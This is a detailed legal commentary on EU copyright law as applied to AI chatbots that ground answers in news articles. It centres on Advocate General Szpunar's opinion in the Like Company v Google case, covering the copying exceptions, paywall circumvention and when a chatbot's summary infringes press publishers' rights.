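Google pleaded the text and data mining exception and the temporary copy exception. The Court's press release does not identify the rule that permits the technical copies, and Cornelißen, who summarised the opinion the day after it appeared, mentions no exception in connection with grounding. A third possibility is that the copies need no exception because the publishers' reproduction right does not cover harmless technical copies.

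The rules would have different consequences:

- Under the mining exception in Article 4, Google could keep a copy for as long as the mining required, but a publisher could opt out.
- Under the temporary copy exception in Article 5(1), a publisher could not opt out, but Google could not build up a lasting store of articles.
- Under a narrower reproduction right, neither restriction would apply.

### Is answering a question "mining"?

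Article 4 covers copying for an automated technique that analyses text "in order to generate information". Grounding clearly involves automated analysis, since software compares the question with thousands of pages, ranks them and selects passages, and the model then identifies the facts in them that answer the question. The definition of text and data mining includes "any" such technique and sets no minimum number of texts.

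German case law also gives Google some support. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the Hamburg judges treated comparing photographs with descriptions as mining. That comparison could be done one picture at a time, and checking whether a passage matches a question is a similar operation.

It is more doubtful whether the last stage, in which the model writes an answer from the selected passages, generates information. A chatbot that summarises one article tells the user what the article already says, whereas a program that measures how often Hungarian newspapers mention Lake Balaton produces a figure that none of them contains. The directive's preamble describes mining as a way to process large amounts of information, gain new knowledge and discover trends. Asking for a summary of a story about a singer does not fit that description well.

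The result might therefore depend on what the user asks. If a user asked how ten newspapers had covered the dolphin plan and where their accounts differed, the answer would contain a comparison that no single newspaper had published. That looks like analysis even on a strict reading. The user in this case, however, asked for a summary of one named article. Providers would find it awkward if the legality of their copying varied with each request, because the system has to retrieve the pages before it can write either kind of answer.

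A court could avoid this by treating search and selection as the mining and the answer as a separate act. Article 4 would then cover the copies made to find the right passage, but the copy placed in the prompt would remain a problem because its purpose is to help the model write the answer. Article 4 permits copying "for the purposes of text and data mining", so Google would have to argue that extracting facts from a passage is still mining when the program immediately reports them to a user.

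The three-step test is also harder to pass for grounding than for training. An article used in training has a tiny effect on millions of answers, few of which compete with it. When an article is used to ground an answer, its publisher may lose a reader who was looking for that article, along with the advertising revenue from the visit. The harm may still be reasonable if the answer gives only facts, which anyone may repeat.

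If Article 4 permits the technical copies, a publisher that validly opts out by reserving its rights should be able to stop them, even when its pages are open to everyone. According to the press release, however, the reproduction right depends on unlawful access and recognisable reuse, not on a rights reservation. The release does mention effective technical measures that restrict scraping, which may overlap with an opt-out in practice. Still, the lack of a separate opt-out condition is some evidence that Szpunar does not rely on Article 4 for grounding, or not on it alone.

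### The temporary copy exception

Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive dates from 2001, when the legislature wanted to make sure that ordinary internet traffic did not infringe copyright. Article 15(3) of the CDSM Directive extends it to the press publishers' right. The exception applies to a copy that meets all of these conditions:

1. The copy is temporary.
2. It is transient or incidental.
3. It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
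4. Its sole purpose is to enable either a lawful use of the work or a transmission in a network between third parties by an intermediary.
5. It has no independent economic significance.

The Court explained most of these conditions in a dispute similar to Like Company's. Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, sold its customers summaries of newspaper articles on subjects they had chosen. Its staff scanned the newspapers, and software turned the scans into text and searched it for the customers' keywords. Each time it found one, it saved the keyword with the five words on either side. It then deleted the text file, and an employee printed the eleven words. The Danish newspaper publishers' association argued that Infopaq needed permission.

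In its first ruling (C-5/08), in 2009, the Court held that even eleven words of an article could be protected if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. It also said that courts must interpret Article 5(1) strictly. A copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the system deletes it automatically. The printout failed this test because paper lasts until someone throws it away.

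The second ruling (C-302/10), in 2012, was more favourable to Infopaq. The Court accepted that a copy could be an integral part of a process even if it was made at the beginning or end and a person had to start the process. It also accepted that summarising newspaper articles without the publishers' consent was a lawful use, because the law did not restrict it. The Court did not count the time and money Infopaq saved by copying as independent economic significance. The copies would have such significance if the company made a separate profit from them, or if the copying changed the work.

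Infopaq gives Google a very close precedent. If software did the work of Infopaq's employees and the articles came from a website instead of a scanner, the process would look much like grounding. But both rulings predate the press publishers' right, which the legislature created partly with media monitoring companies in mind. Article 15 may now restrict a summary that the law did not restrict in 2012, so the second ruling alone does not establish that Gemini's answers are lawful.

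*Public Relations Consultants Association* (C-360/13) concerned the copies a computer makes when someone reads a web page. British public relations firms subscribed to Meltwater, an online press-monitoring service. Meltwater had a licence from the newspapers, but the newspapers' licensing agency argued that the firms needed one too, because a computer copies a page onto the screen and into the browser's cache, a store of recently visited pages on the hard disk.

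The Court rejected that argument in 2014. The on-screen copy disappears when the reader leaves the page. The cached copy may last longer, but the Court treated it as incidental because it had no existence or purpose independent of viewing the page. Internet users could therefore browse without asking for permission.

### Applying the conditions to grounding

The copies in a server's memory have a good chance of satisfying the first three conditions. They last for seconds, the system deletes them automatically, and a grounded answer is impossible without them. The same goes for the passages in the prompt if they are deleted once the model has answered. If the system keeps them so that the user can continue the conversation next month, they start to resemble Infopaq's printout, which lasted until someone threw it away.

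The search index is much harder to bring under Article 5(1). Google keeps its copy of a page to answer any number of future questions, and replaces it when the page changes. That copy may be temporary in that it will not last for ever, but it lasts far longer than any one answer requires. The browser cache in the British case also outlasted the visit to a page, but it had no purpose of its own, whereas an index is the basis of a search engine. If grounding relies mainly on the index, as Google's documentation suggests, Article 5(1) may exempt the copies made for each answer but not the stored copy from which they are made.

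Under the condition of lawful use, whether the exception covers the technical copy depends partly on the answer. If Gemini reports only the facts in an article, the press publishers' right does not restrict the answer, and the copy behind it enables a lawful use. If the answer reuses the article's form of expression so closely that it infringes, the copy has enabled an unlawful use and loses the exception. A copy can also lose the exception because the access was unlawful. In 2017 the Court refused to apply Article 5(1) to people who streamed films from pirate sites with a media player (*Stichting Brein v Wullems*, C-527/15), partly because they knew that the offer was unauthorised.

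A provider would have to show that the lawful use is the copy's *sole* purpose. A company that also used the retrieved pages to train its next model, or stored them to test its software, would have a second purpose. Google's 2025 terms for developers who use grounding let Google keep their prompts and the resulting answers for 30 days, partly for debugging. This does not prove that Google also keeps the retrieved pages, but a national court would need to check whether it does.

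Economic significance is the condition most open to dispute. In 2025 Google charged developers $35 for every 1,000 grounded prompts above a free allowance, so access to current web pages has a price. Google could argue that developers pay for accurate answers and that the copies are just a step in producing them, like the scans Infopaq made. A publisher could reply that some AI companies pay for licences to use news articles in their chatbots' answers, which suggests that the text has a market value of its own even if nobody sees the copy. The second *Infopaq* ruling favours Google, since Infopaq also made its money from newspapers it did not publish.

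The British case helps Google less than it first appears to. One reason the Court saw no unreasonable prejudice to authors was that the website's publisher needed their permission to put the works online. The reader was viewing works that someone else had already cleared with the rightholders, and Meltwater had taken a licence. When Gemini retrieves an article, Google may be closer to Meltwater's position than to the reader's. But Like Company put its articles online itself and let anyone open them, so Google can argue that its software only does what a browser does.

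The Wolters Kluwer post also notes that processing a website on demand is not new, and mentions Google Translate as an example. Google Translate also has to copy a page before translating it. However, a translation follows its source sentence by sentence, while a summary may take only the facts. If Article 5(1) depends on the lawfulness of the final use, what the user receives matters more than how long this kind of processing has existed.

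### A narrower reproduction right

The third possibility is that the press publishers' right does not cover harmless technical copies at all. The right protects the publisher's investment in producing the publication, as the press release explains, and is not meant to give publishers a monopoly on news. One could infer that it covers copying only if the copying threatens that investment.

The Court took this approach to another right that protects investment, the special EU right in databases. In *CV-Online Latvia* (C-762/19), the owner of a website with job advertisements sued the operator of a search engine that copied and indexed them. In 2021 the Court held that the owner could object only if the search engine endangered the owner's chance of recovering its investment, and told the national court to weigh that risk against the interests of users and competitors. Szpunar was the Advocate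 General in that case too, and had proposed that courts look for such harm.

The idea would be hard to apply to press publishers. The database right has its own definitions, which refer to a substantial investment and to the extraction of a substantial part. Article 15(1) instead gives publishers the reproduction right from Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, which expressly covers temporary and indirect copies. If that right did not cover brief internal copies, Article 5(1) would be largely unnecessary, because the legislature wrote it to exempt such copies.

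Szpunar calls the copies made during grounding "technical reproductions", and he regards copying for training as reproduction too. He could still hold that some reproductions have no legal relevance, which would fit his phrase "legally relevant". But "freely permitted" sounds more like an exception. In the press release, the Court uses similar language about training, where free use expressly results from the mining exception.

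### The argument over inputs and outputs

At the March 2026 hearing, Szpunar suggested that a court might have to look at the whole chain from training to answer. His suggestion arose from a question about the Rome II Regulation, the EU law that determines which country's rules govern claims for damage outside a contract. Google's lawyer said that the law of the country where the publisher sought protection, in this case Hungary, should apply, but that courts would have to examine each act separately.

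Szpunar cited *Acacia*, a case about designs, to support considering the acts together. Google's lawyer replied with *Austro-Mechana*, a case about cloud storage in which the Court had analysed each act separately. Szpunar objected that the comparison did not work because *Austro-Mechana* concerned private copying. He gave the example of a book reproduced without permission in one country and distributed in another.

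Guadamuz called this a "bomb" and thought the comparison with a book misleading. He argued that training produces a model that contains no copies as such. He preferred a comparison with someone who reads a book in one country and then recites or summarises it in another, though he dislikes likening machines to people. The recital might infringe and the summary might not, but either would be a separate act from making the copy the person read. He feared that courts would otherwise treat the statistical patterns in a model as copies, and find that an answer infringed because of something that happened during training.

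His criticism is persuasive about training. Courts may have good reason to look at a defendant's conduct as a whole when they choose which country's law applies, but one infringing act does not make every act in the chain infringing. Guadamuz was concerned with training data, however. In grounding, the input is the text of an article, which the system gives the model moments before it answers, so the article can be connected to the answer without treating a statistical pattern as a copy.

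In the opinion, Szpunar separates the acts more carefully than his questions had suggested. He first examines the technical copies, then asks whether the answer constitutes a reproduction "in itself". Of the two factors in the press release, unlawful access concerns the input to grounding and recognisable reuse concerns its output. If Gemini got past a paywall and then reported only bare facts, the technical copy would infringe but the answer would not. Google and Guadamuz had asked for this kind of separate analysis.

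The choice of exception matters in the opposite case, where Gemini lawfully opens a free article and then reproduces most of its wording. The answer infringes, but the copy in the server's memory may not. Article 5(1) would not cover that copy, because it served an unlawful use. Article 4 might still cover it, because that exception depends on how the provider got access and whether the publisher opted out, and does not expressly require the eventual answer to be lawful.

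Applying Article 5(1) to grounding would therefore restore some of the connection between input and output that Guadamuz opposed for training. It would also explain both of Szpunar's factors, since either unlawful access or an infringing answer can make a use unlawful. Article 4 explains the first factor well, but not the second. A narrower reproduction right doesn't explain the first, because how someone obtains a text does not affect how much of it they copy. On this evidence, Article 5(1) fits the two factors best, although it is also the rule under which Google would find it hardest to justify a stored index.

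## Why can scraping behind a paywall infringe?

A chatbot's software has to copy an article before it can use it, and Szpunar would treat that copy as an infringement if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the example of getting around an effective technical measure such as a paywall, whether the measure restricts reading or only scraping. The release introduces this example with "in particular", so access can presumably be unlawful in other ways.

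### Answers that repeat only facts

A copy scraped from behind a paywall appears to infringe even if the chatbot's answer contains only facts. Schrepel, Rijo and Cornelißen all present unlawful access and recognisable reuse as alternatives, though the press release joins them with "and", which might suggest that a publisher has to prove both. The order of the opinion supports treating them as alternatives, because Szpunar deals with the technical copies before the answer. Also, a publisher with an open website could never win if it had to prove both, because its pages have no barrier to get around.

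Suppose a newspaper reveals, to subscribers only, that a minister owns an undeclared flat. A chatbot gets past the paywall and reports this in one sentence, in its own words. That sentence doesn't infringe copyright, because anyone may repeat a fact, but the copy of the article in the server's memory does.

This arguably gives the newspaper indirect control over the fact, but the control is limited because the newspaper can object only to how the chatbot obtained the text. A rival journalist can subscribe, read the story and report it the same day, and the chatbot can then use the rival's report. While the story remains exclusive, however, in practice the newspaper has something close to a short monopoly on the news, which the press publishers' right is not supposed to confer.

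At point 234, in Schrepel's paraphrase, Szpunar reasons that chatbots that circumvent access restrictions threaten publishers and add little value. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions is selling access, and some people will not pay for a story that a chatbot has already told them. The claim about value is more debatable, since a reader who cannot afford the newspaper benefits from learning about the minister's flat. Perhaps Szpunar means that the chatbot only passes on what the publisher was already offering for sale. At the previous point he says that chatbot answers may foster "synergy" with the press, so he seems to object to bypassing access restrictions, not to chatbots reporting the news.

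### How unlawful access defeats the exceptions

Copying an article into a server's memory falls within the wording of the reproduction right, however the server obtained the text. If access was unlawful, the exceptions that might otherwise permit the copy do not apply.

Article 4(1) of the CDSM Directive permits mining only of "lawfully accessible" works. The phrase does not specify who must have access, and a subscriber-only article is lawfully accessible to every subscriber. Recital 14 in the directive's preamble explains lawful access as access under an open access policy, under a contract such as a subscription, or by other lawful means. It also covers content freely available online. That recital is about research organisations, but recital 18, which is about Article 4, requires the person relying on the exception to have accessed the work lawfully, so a chatbot company cannot rely on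 other people's subscriptions.

The temporary copy exception in Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive requires a "lawful use" but not lawful access. Recital 33 defines a lawful use as one that the rightholder has authorised or that the law does not restrict. Google could therefore argue that summarising the facts in an article is a lawful use even if the article is behind a paywall, since the law does not restrict summaries of facts. Two rulings of the Court make this argument difficult.

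In *ACI Adam* (C-435/12), importers and manufacturers of blank CDs and other recording media challenged the levy they paid in the Netherlands to compensate authors for private copying. The Dutch authorities had set the levy high enough to cover copies made from pirated files. The exception for private copying does not mention where the copied work comes from, but in 2014 the Court limited it to copies from lawful sources. It reasoned that a wider exception would encourage the circulation of pirated works and reduce lawful sales, and that authors should not have to tolerate infringements of their rights.

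The other ruling is *Stichting Brein v Wullems*, usually known as *Filmspeler* after the media player involved. Jack Wullems sold the player with pre-installed add-ons that linked to unauthorised streams of films. Streaming leaves only fleeting copies in the player's memory, but the Court still refused buyers the exception because they knew that the offer was unauthorised and because such viewing normally reduces the number of lawful transactions.

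The harm is similar when a chatbot gets past a paywall, since someone who might have paid for the article no longer needs to. But both rulings concerned works that someone had circulated without permission. The article behind a paywall is the publisher's lawful copy, and only the access is wrongful. Extending the rulings from unlawful sources to unlawful access therefore needs further support.

Scraping behind a paywall can infringe because Article 6 of the InfoSoc Directive requires member states to protect effective technological measures against circumvention by anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. Article 15(3) of the CDSM Directive extends this protection to press publications. It is hard to call a summary a use that the law does not restrict if producing it depends on unlawful circumvention.

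A publisher could also sue for the circumvention itself. But if the copy itself infringes, the publisher does not have to prove what the company knew to stop the copying, although knowledge still matters for damages.

The CDSM Directive does not allow a person to bypass a technical barrier, even if they are entitled to mine the article behind it. Article 7(2) instead requires member states to step in if the barrier prevents someone with lawful access from using a mining exception and the publisher does not solve the problem voluntarily. A subscriber can therefore ask for a copy that software can analyse.

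### Why the restriction has to be technical

The Court had already considered paywalls in *Svensson* (C-466/12), where Swedish journalists objected to a website that linked to their newspaper articles. It ruled in 2014 that anyone may link to a freely available article. A link that lets people get around a paywall needs the rightholder's permission, because it brings the article to people they had not taken into account.

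*VG Bild-Kunst* (C-392/19) clarified what form a restriction must take. The German Digital Library shows small versions of artworks from museums and other institutions. VG Bild-Kunst, a collecting society for visual artists, would license the pictures only if the library's operator took effective measures against framing (displaying a picture from one website inside a page of another). In 2021 the Grand Chamber held that framing a picture by circumventing such measures requires permission.

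The judges added that a rightholder can limit consent to framing only through effective technological measures within the meaning of Article 6. Without them, internet users might find it hard to tell whether the rightholder objected. In a 2010 case about links to online maps, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected any technical barrier that outsiders could recognise, whether or not it was effective in the sense of Article 6. *VG Bild-Kunst* leaves little room for that approach.

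For press publishers, this means that a clause in a website's terms of use that forbids bots probably does not make their access unlawful. But the ruling also helps publishers, because the measures restricted only one way of reusing the library's pictures, which anyone could view. A publisher may likewise let everyone read an article and still use a technical measure against scraping.

Szpunar was also the Advocate General in that case, and he advised the Court to disregard measures against framing where users had to click a link to see the picture. He thought those measures restricted only how a picture appeared on the screen, not access to it. The Court disagreed. His present proposal, which covers measures against scraping as well as paywalls, is closer to the Court's 2021 position than to his own earlier one.

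*VG Bild-Kunst* was about communication to the public, whereas the copies made to produce a chatbot's answer involve the reproduction right. The concern about legal certainty applies to both rights, but it is weaker for a technology company that runs its own crawlers than for a person who embeds a picture in a blog.

### The same limits for training data

Szpunar applies similar limits to training. According to Cornelißen, the obviously illegal sources that Szpunar rules out include pirate sites and shadow libraries, and developers may not circumvent technical protection either. Shadow libraries are websites that offer large collections of books and research papers without the rightholders' permission.

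The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, contains much the same commitments. Signatories promise that their training crawlers will not circumvent effective technological measures, including paywalls. They also promise to exclude websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. This gives "obviously illegal" a fairly workable meaning, because a company can check an official finding instead of judging every website itself. But the promises cover the collection of training data and do not expressly extend to grounding.

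American law has no general requirement of lawful access, but the source of the copies has mattered there too. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained its models on them, but not when it built a permanent library from pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

### Seven ways a chatbot might find an article

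| Where the chatbot finds the article | Is the access unlawful? |
|---|---|
| A page that is open to everyone | No |
| A page for subscribers only | Yes, if the chatbot gets around the barrier |
| A metered page, which allows each reader a few free articles | Unsettled |
| A page that sends the full text to every browser but hides it from non-subscribers | Unsettled |
| A page that people may read freely but that blocks bots | Yes, if the chatbot gets around an effective block |
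| A page with only a robots.txt instruction | Probably not |
| An unauthorised copy on another website | Yes for an obvious pirate site, otherwise unsettled |

Like Company's own website belongs in the first row, so the company would have to win on the content of Gemini's answers. Terms of use would probably not change this. In *Kneschke v LAION*, the Hamburg Regional Court treated the photograph as lawfully accessible because anyone could view it online, even though the picture agency banned automated programs.

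The legal question is simple for a subscribers-only page if the chatbot company has no subscription. If the company takes out one ordinary subscription and uses it to answer questions from millions of people, it has the kind of contract that recital 14 mentions but is almost certainly breaching that contract. *VG Bild-Kunst* suggests that a contract term is not enough to restrict access, but the judges were concerned about people who could not know what the rightholder wanted, whereas a subscriber has agreed to the terms.

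The subscription may also belong to the user, as when a newspaper subscriber asks a chatbot to summarise an article about pensions. The user has lawful access, and Article 15(1) exempts private and non-commercial uses by individual users. That exemption does not necessarily cover the company whose servers copy the article for a fee.

Google has a further possible defence that few other companies share. Publishers often let its search crawler read the full text of paid articles so that the articles appear in search results, and Google publishes instructions for labelling such pages. If Gemini bases an answer on the indexed text, Google has not circumvented the paywall, because the publisher let the crawler in, though for a different purpose. Recital 14 does not address whether access that is lawful for search is also lawful for a chatbot. If grounding relies mainly on the index, this question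 may well matter more in practice than deliberate attempts to get past a paywall.

It is unclear how a metered paywall's limit applies to a chatbot. If a newspaper offers each reader five free articles a month, a chatbot that fetches one seems to be within the allowance, but it may use that article to answer ten thousand people. A court could find the access lawful and leave the publisher to complain about the answers. It could also find that the meter limits how much each person can read, and that a system reading on behalf of thousands defeats its purpose. The publisher's case would be much stronger if the company running the chatbot had deliberately interfered with the count.

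A page with hidden text is a difficult case because the publisher's server sends the whole article to everyone who requests the page, and the page then covers part of it. Google could argue that nothing has been locked and that its software merely received what the publisher sent. The publisher could answer that an ordinary visitor cannot read the article and can see that it is for subscribers. German courts have given some support to such barriers. In 2015 the Hamburg Regional Court protected one that the newspaper *Bild* used on its website against readers with ad blockers.

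Knowledge may also be harder to prove here than with a login page. A person sees a message asking for payment, but software that extracts text may process the message like any other text. A machine-readable label marking the article as not free would remove most of that doubt.

A working block on bots falls within the wording of the press release, which refers to measures that restrict the extraction of a publication. This seems to conflict with recital 14, because the article is freely available online to anyone with a browser. Article 6(3) of the InfoSoc Directive helps to resolve the conflict, because its definition of technological measures covers technology that prevents or restricts acts the rightholder has not authorised, and mentions copy control as well as access control. A publisher may thus let people read an article freely while still blocking bots from extracting it.

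Unlike a paywall, a robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone but does not stop a crawler that ignores it. On the reasoning in *VG Bild-Kunst*, it is hard to call this an effective measure. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to opt out of training, but that is a separate matter. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass and came to a similar conclusion under American law when he rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI.

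There is a little evidence on the other side. At point 227, in a sentence Schrepel quotes, Szpunar mentions robots.txt together with "other measures designed to block those bots". That sentence concerns how such measures affect a website's search ranking, so it probably does not decide whether robots.txt is effective. Still, a large company can easily read the file, and a publisher could fairly say that the uncertainty that troubled the judges in 2021 does not exist here.

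Finally, the chatbot may find a subscriber-only article on a website that has copied it without permission. The chatbot bypasses no barrier there, but *ACI Adam* and *Filmspeler* suggest that its own copy is unlawful because the source is. A notorious pirate site is easy to recognise. But a search system will also find articles that someone has pasted into a forum or reposted on a blog, alongside copies that a partner newspaper has published under licence, and software cannot easily tell the unauthorised copies from the licensed ones.

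In *ACI Adam* the Court did not ask whether the person making the copy knew that the source was unlawful, whereas in *Filmspeler* it relied partly on the buyers' knowledge. In *GS Media* (C-160/15), a 2016 case about links to leaked photographs, the Court presumed that someone who posts links for profit has checked whether the publication was lawful. That presumption would be very demanding if applied to a chatbot that retrieves thousands of pages a second. Szpunar's limit on training data is more lenient because it refers to *obviously* illegal sources, but he may not intend the same limit for grounding.

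### What makes a measure effective

Under Article 6(3), a measure is effective if the rightholder uses it to control the use of a work and it "achieves the protection objective". Read literally, this would make the legal protection useless, because any barrier that someone gets past has failed to achieve its objective and so would not be protected.

Courts have mostly avoided treating a protection measure as ineffective just because it can be circumvented. In 2007 a district court in Helsinki decided that DVD encryption was no longer effective because programs to defeat it were widely available, but the appeal court reversed the decision a year later. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (C-355/12), a 2014 case about video game consoles, the Court of Justice said that protection does not have to be absolute to be effective. The Hamburg Regional Court held in 2023 that YouTube's protection against downloading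 was effective even though free software could overcome it, because an average user could not do so without help.

The average user is a sensible standard for a paywall, which is meant to keep out people. It works less well for a block on bots, which is meant to stop only machines. A court might have to ask instead whether the block stops an ordinary crawler. But crawlers improve, and a block that worked in 2023 might not work now.

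The same problem arises with geo-blocking, which restricts a website to visitors from certain countries. A dispute about Anne Frank's manuscripts (C-788/24) concerns an edition that its publishers put online for countries where copyright has expired. They blocked visitors from the Netherlands, where copyright still applies, but some can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos delivered his opinion on 15 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Advocate General issued opinion on effective geo-blocking and communication to public*. The IPKat post *‘You can’t always get what you want’ from a borderless VPN-driven internet* raises the question of who should bear the burden if even state-of-the-art geo-blocking cannot stop visitors from getting around it.

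In that case, unusually, the copyright owner argues that the barrier is too weak, whereas a copyright owner suing over scraping has to argue that it is strong enough. A high standard would therefore help rightholders in the first kind of case but hurt them in scraping disputes. It would also favour large newspaper groups, which can afford the best protection, over regional websites like Like Company's. A standard that takes account of cost would be fairer to small publishers, and *Nintendo* gives it some support, because the Court told national judges to consider the relative costs of different measures.

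### Proving how a bot got in

A publisher can see which visitors its server has recorded, but not what happens inside the chatbot company's systems. If a chatbot reports something that the publisher printed only behind its paywall, that is suspicious, but the information might have come from a newsletter, a social media post or another newspaper's account of the story. Hallucination weakens the evidence further, because the chatbot may have invented a detail, as Gemini did with the dolphin pool.

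EU law leaves the burden of proof largely to national courts. As a rule, a claimant has to prove the infringement, and a defendant who relies on an exception has to prove that its conditions are met. The choice of legal basis could therefore decide some cases. If unlawful access is part of the infringement, the publisher must prove that the chatbot got around the paywall, but if lawful access is a condition of an exception, Google must prove that the chatbot did not. According to the press release, unlawful access brings the use within the publisher's right, which suggests that the publisher bears the burden. However, the case law discussed above mostly concerns the conditions of exceptions.

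Under Article 6 of Directive 2004/48/EC on the enforcement of intellectual property rights, a publisher that has presented reasonably available evidence can ask the court to order the other side to produce more. For a chatbot, the useful evidence would be a record of which pages the system retrieved for a particular question and where it got them, if the company has kept one.

Publishers can also test for scraping. In a lawsuit filed in New York in October 2025 against Perplexity, an AI search company, and three companies that collect web data, Reddit says it created a post that only Google's search crawler could reach. It alleges that Perplexity's service could report the post's contents within hours. The test is good evidence that the text passed through Google's search results, though it does not by itself show who took it from there.

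French senators proposed a more general solution in December 2025. Their bill would presume that an AI provider has used protected content if there are plausible signs that it did, and the provider would then have to prove otherwise. This presumption would help a publisher show that a chatbot used an article, but the publisher might still need to show that the access was unlawful.

### When somebody else did the scraping

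Some chatbot companies buy search results or ready-made text from other businesses rather than collecting every page themselves. One of those businesses may have got past the paywall before the chatbot company received the article. The question in the press release is whether "the chatbot" accessed the publication unlawfully, which fits this situation poorly.

If the scraper worked on the chatbot company's instructions, a court would have little reason to treat the scraper and the company differently. The code of practice for AI training takes this approach by extending signatories' promises to crawlers that others operate on their behalf. The case is harder if the scraper is an independent supplier. The chatbot company can say that it circumvented nothing and bought the text in good faith. The publisher can rely on *ACI Adam*, where the Court refused the exception to people who copied pirated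 files, even though they had not made the original pirate copies.

The chatbot company may therefore be making an unlawful copy without meaning to do anything wrong. In copyright law, an honest mistake is generally no defence to a claim that the copying must stop. Companies would have to ask their suppliers how they obtained each article. A supplier that sells full texts from a subscription newspaper and cannot show a licence ought to arouse suspicion, but the company may have no practical way to check a supplier that returns short passages from millions of pages.

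## When does the answer itself infringe?

If a chatbot has lawful access to an article, the publisher's case depends on the answer the user receives. According to the EU Court of Justice's press release, Szpunar would treat the answer as a reproduction if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original.

Under Szpunar's test, an answer infringes only if the original is recognisable in it and the answer also replaces the original. If a chatbot quotes one memorable sentence, the source is recognisable, but the answer does not infringe because most readers still need the article to learn the rest. An answer that lists every fact in new words and a different order may leave readers with no reason to visit the website, but it does not infringe either, because it does not reuse the article's expression.

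Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026), a Polish newspaper article, describes Like Company's main complaint, which was that Gemini's answer was so complete that users no longer had to visit the site. Under Szpunar's test, completeness alone is not enough for an answer to infringe.

### Why the facts stay free

A newspaper that covers a council meeting pays for a reporter, an editor and a website. The press publishers' right protects that investment but doesn't give the newspaper a monopoly on the news. If it did, the first newspaper to report a vote could stop every other news site from mentioning it.

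The result is slightly odd, because finding out what the council decided often costs more than writing it up, yet the right covers only the writing. American law once went further. In *International News Service v Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court let a news agency stop a rival from selling its news while it was still fresh, even in rewritten form. The EU legislature could have created a similar short-lived right, but it excluded mere facts instead.

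Szpunar described the purpose of the right in more economic terms in his earlier opinion on Meta and Italy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on that opinion, *Advocate General Szpunar* (2025), refers to a "drastic reduction" in publishers' revenues. According to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*, he saw the right as a way to set conditions for the use of publications and to give publishers a fair share of what online services earn from them. A publisher could argue from this that a full factual summary should count as a use because the service earns money from the publisher's work. But publishers can claim a share only for uses that the right covers, and the directive's preamble excludes facts from it.

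According to Schrepel, Szpunar says at point 159 that the web rested on a bargain in which websites let search engines crawl them in return for traffic. A chatbot that answers the reader's question uses a site's content but may send it no visitors. The loss is probably greatest for routine local news, where people want a simple fact, such as whether a road is closed or who won an election. Columnists are less at risk because people read them for the writing.

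Facts and expression are sometimes hard to separate. In *Funke Medien* (C-469/17), a German publisher put confidential military reports on Afghanistan online, and the government relied on copyright to have them removed. The Court said in 2019 that copyright does not protect a purely informative report whose content essentially determines its wording. Content also largely determines the wording of many sentences in news stories, since there are only a few sensible ways to say that a ferry will stop running on 30 April.

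### Recognisable expression

The recognisability requirement resembles the Court's approach to music sampling in *Pelham* (C-476/17). In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by Kraftwerk, and looped it under a rap song. The Court ruled in 2019 that a record producer can forbid even a very short sample, unless a musician has changed it for a new work so that it is unrecognisable to the ear. Szpunar, also the Advocate General in that case, had proposed a rule without that limit.

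*Pelham* is a good model for the press publishers' right because the record producer's right also protects an investment and does not depend on originality. The Court reasoned that a producer can still earn a satisfactory return if someone uses an unrecognisable sample. It also wanted to leave room for artistic freedom. That matters less for a chatbot that summarises the news, although the public's freedom to receive information may be relevant instead.

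Szpunar later proposed applying the same idea to copyright works in a dispute about furniture designs. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AG Szpunar's Opinion in Mio/konektra* (2025) explains that he combined two rules. Under *Infopaq*, copying even a small part of a work can infringe if that part is original, and under *Pelham* the part must be recognisable in the new product. In December 2025 the Court likewise asked whether creative elements of the work were recognisable in the alleged copy, and held that a similar overall impression was not enough.

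Article 15 does not expressly require originality, so a court applying it to a plain news report may have to decide which features of the text count as its "form of expression". The publisher will probably point to the choice and order of details, the comparisons and the wording. A reader could recognise an article from these features even if a chatbot had replaced most of the words.

Rijo reports that, according to the opinion, paraphrase therefore does not by itself make an answer lawful. Cornelißen likewise distinguishes summaries of facts from retellings that stay close to the text. If paraphrase were enough, the right would be almost worthless against a language model, which can replace every word in an article within seconds. A translation also changes every word, yet few people would say that it no longer uses the original's expression.

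Google could argue that a close retelling is an adaptation, which the publishers' right does not cover. Copyright traditionally distinguishes copying a work from adapting it, and Article 15 gives publishers only the reproduction right and the making available right. *Pelham* makes this argument difficult, because the Court treated recognisable use of a sample as reproduction even though Pelham had altered it slightly.

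American judges have drawn a similar line. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let news publishers pursue a claim against the AI company Cohere over summaries that, they said, followed their articles closely enough to substitute for them. Earlier that year Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over summaries from OpenAI's and Microsoft's products. Those summaries differed from its articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. American law uses a different test, but the two decisions suggest that judges can tell a retelling from a list of facts, at least in clear cases.

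### Replacing the original

In *Pelham*, a sample could infringe even though listeners would not play the rap song instead of the Kraftwerk track. Szpunar requires that the user no longer need the original, which gives press publishers less protection than record producers have. Article 15(1) excludes "very short extracts", and this probably helps to explain the difference, since record producers face no such exclusion.

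According to the directive's preamble, that exclusion exists because using a few words may not undermine a publisher's investment. The preamble adds that courts must not interpret the exclusion so broadly that the right loses its effect. When France and Italy wrote the directive into national law, they turned this limit into a test very like Szpunar's. Under French law, the right loses its effect if short extracts replace the publication or relieve the reader of the need to consult it. Italian law defines a very short extract as a portion that does not remove the need to read the whole article.

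A fixed word limit would be easier to apply, but it is an unreliable measure of how much an excerpt reveals. In 2015 an arbitration board at the German patent office proposed a limit of seven words for an earlier German version of the right. Seven words can give away the whole of a short story ("Mayor resigns after police search his office"), while fifty words from a long investigation may reveal very little.

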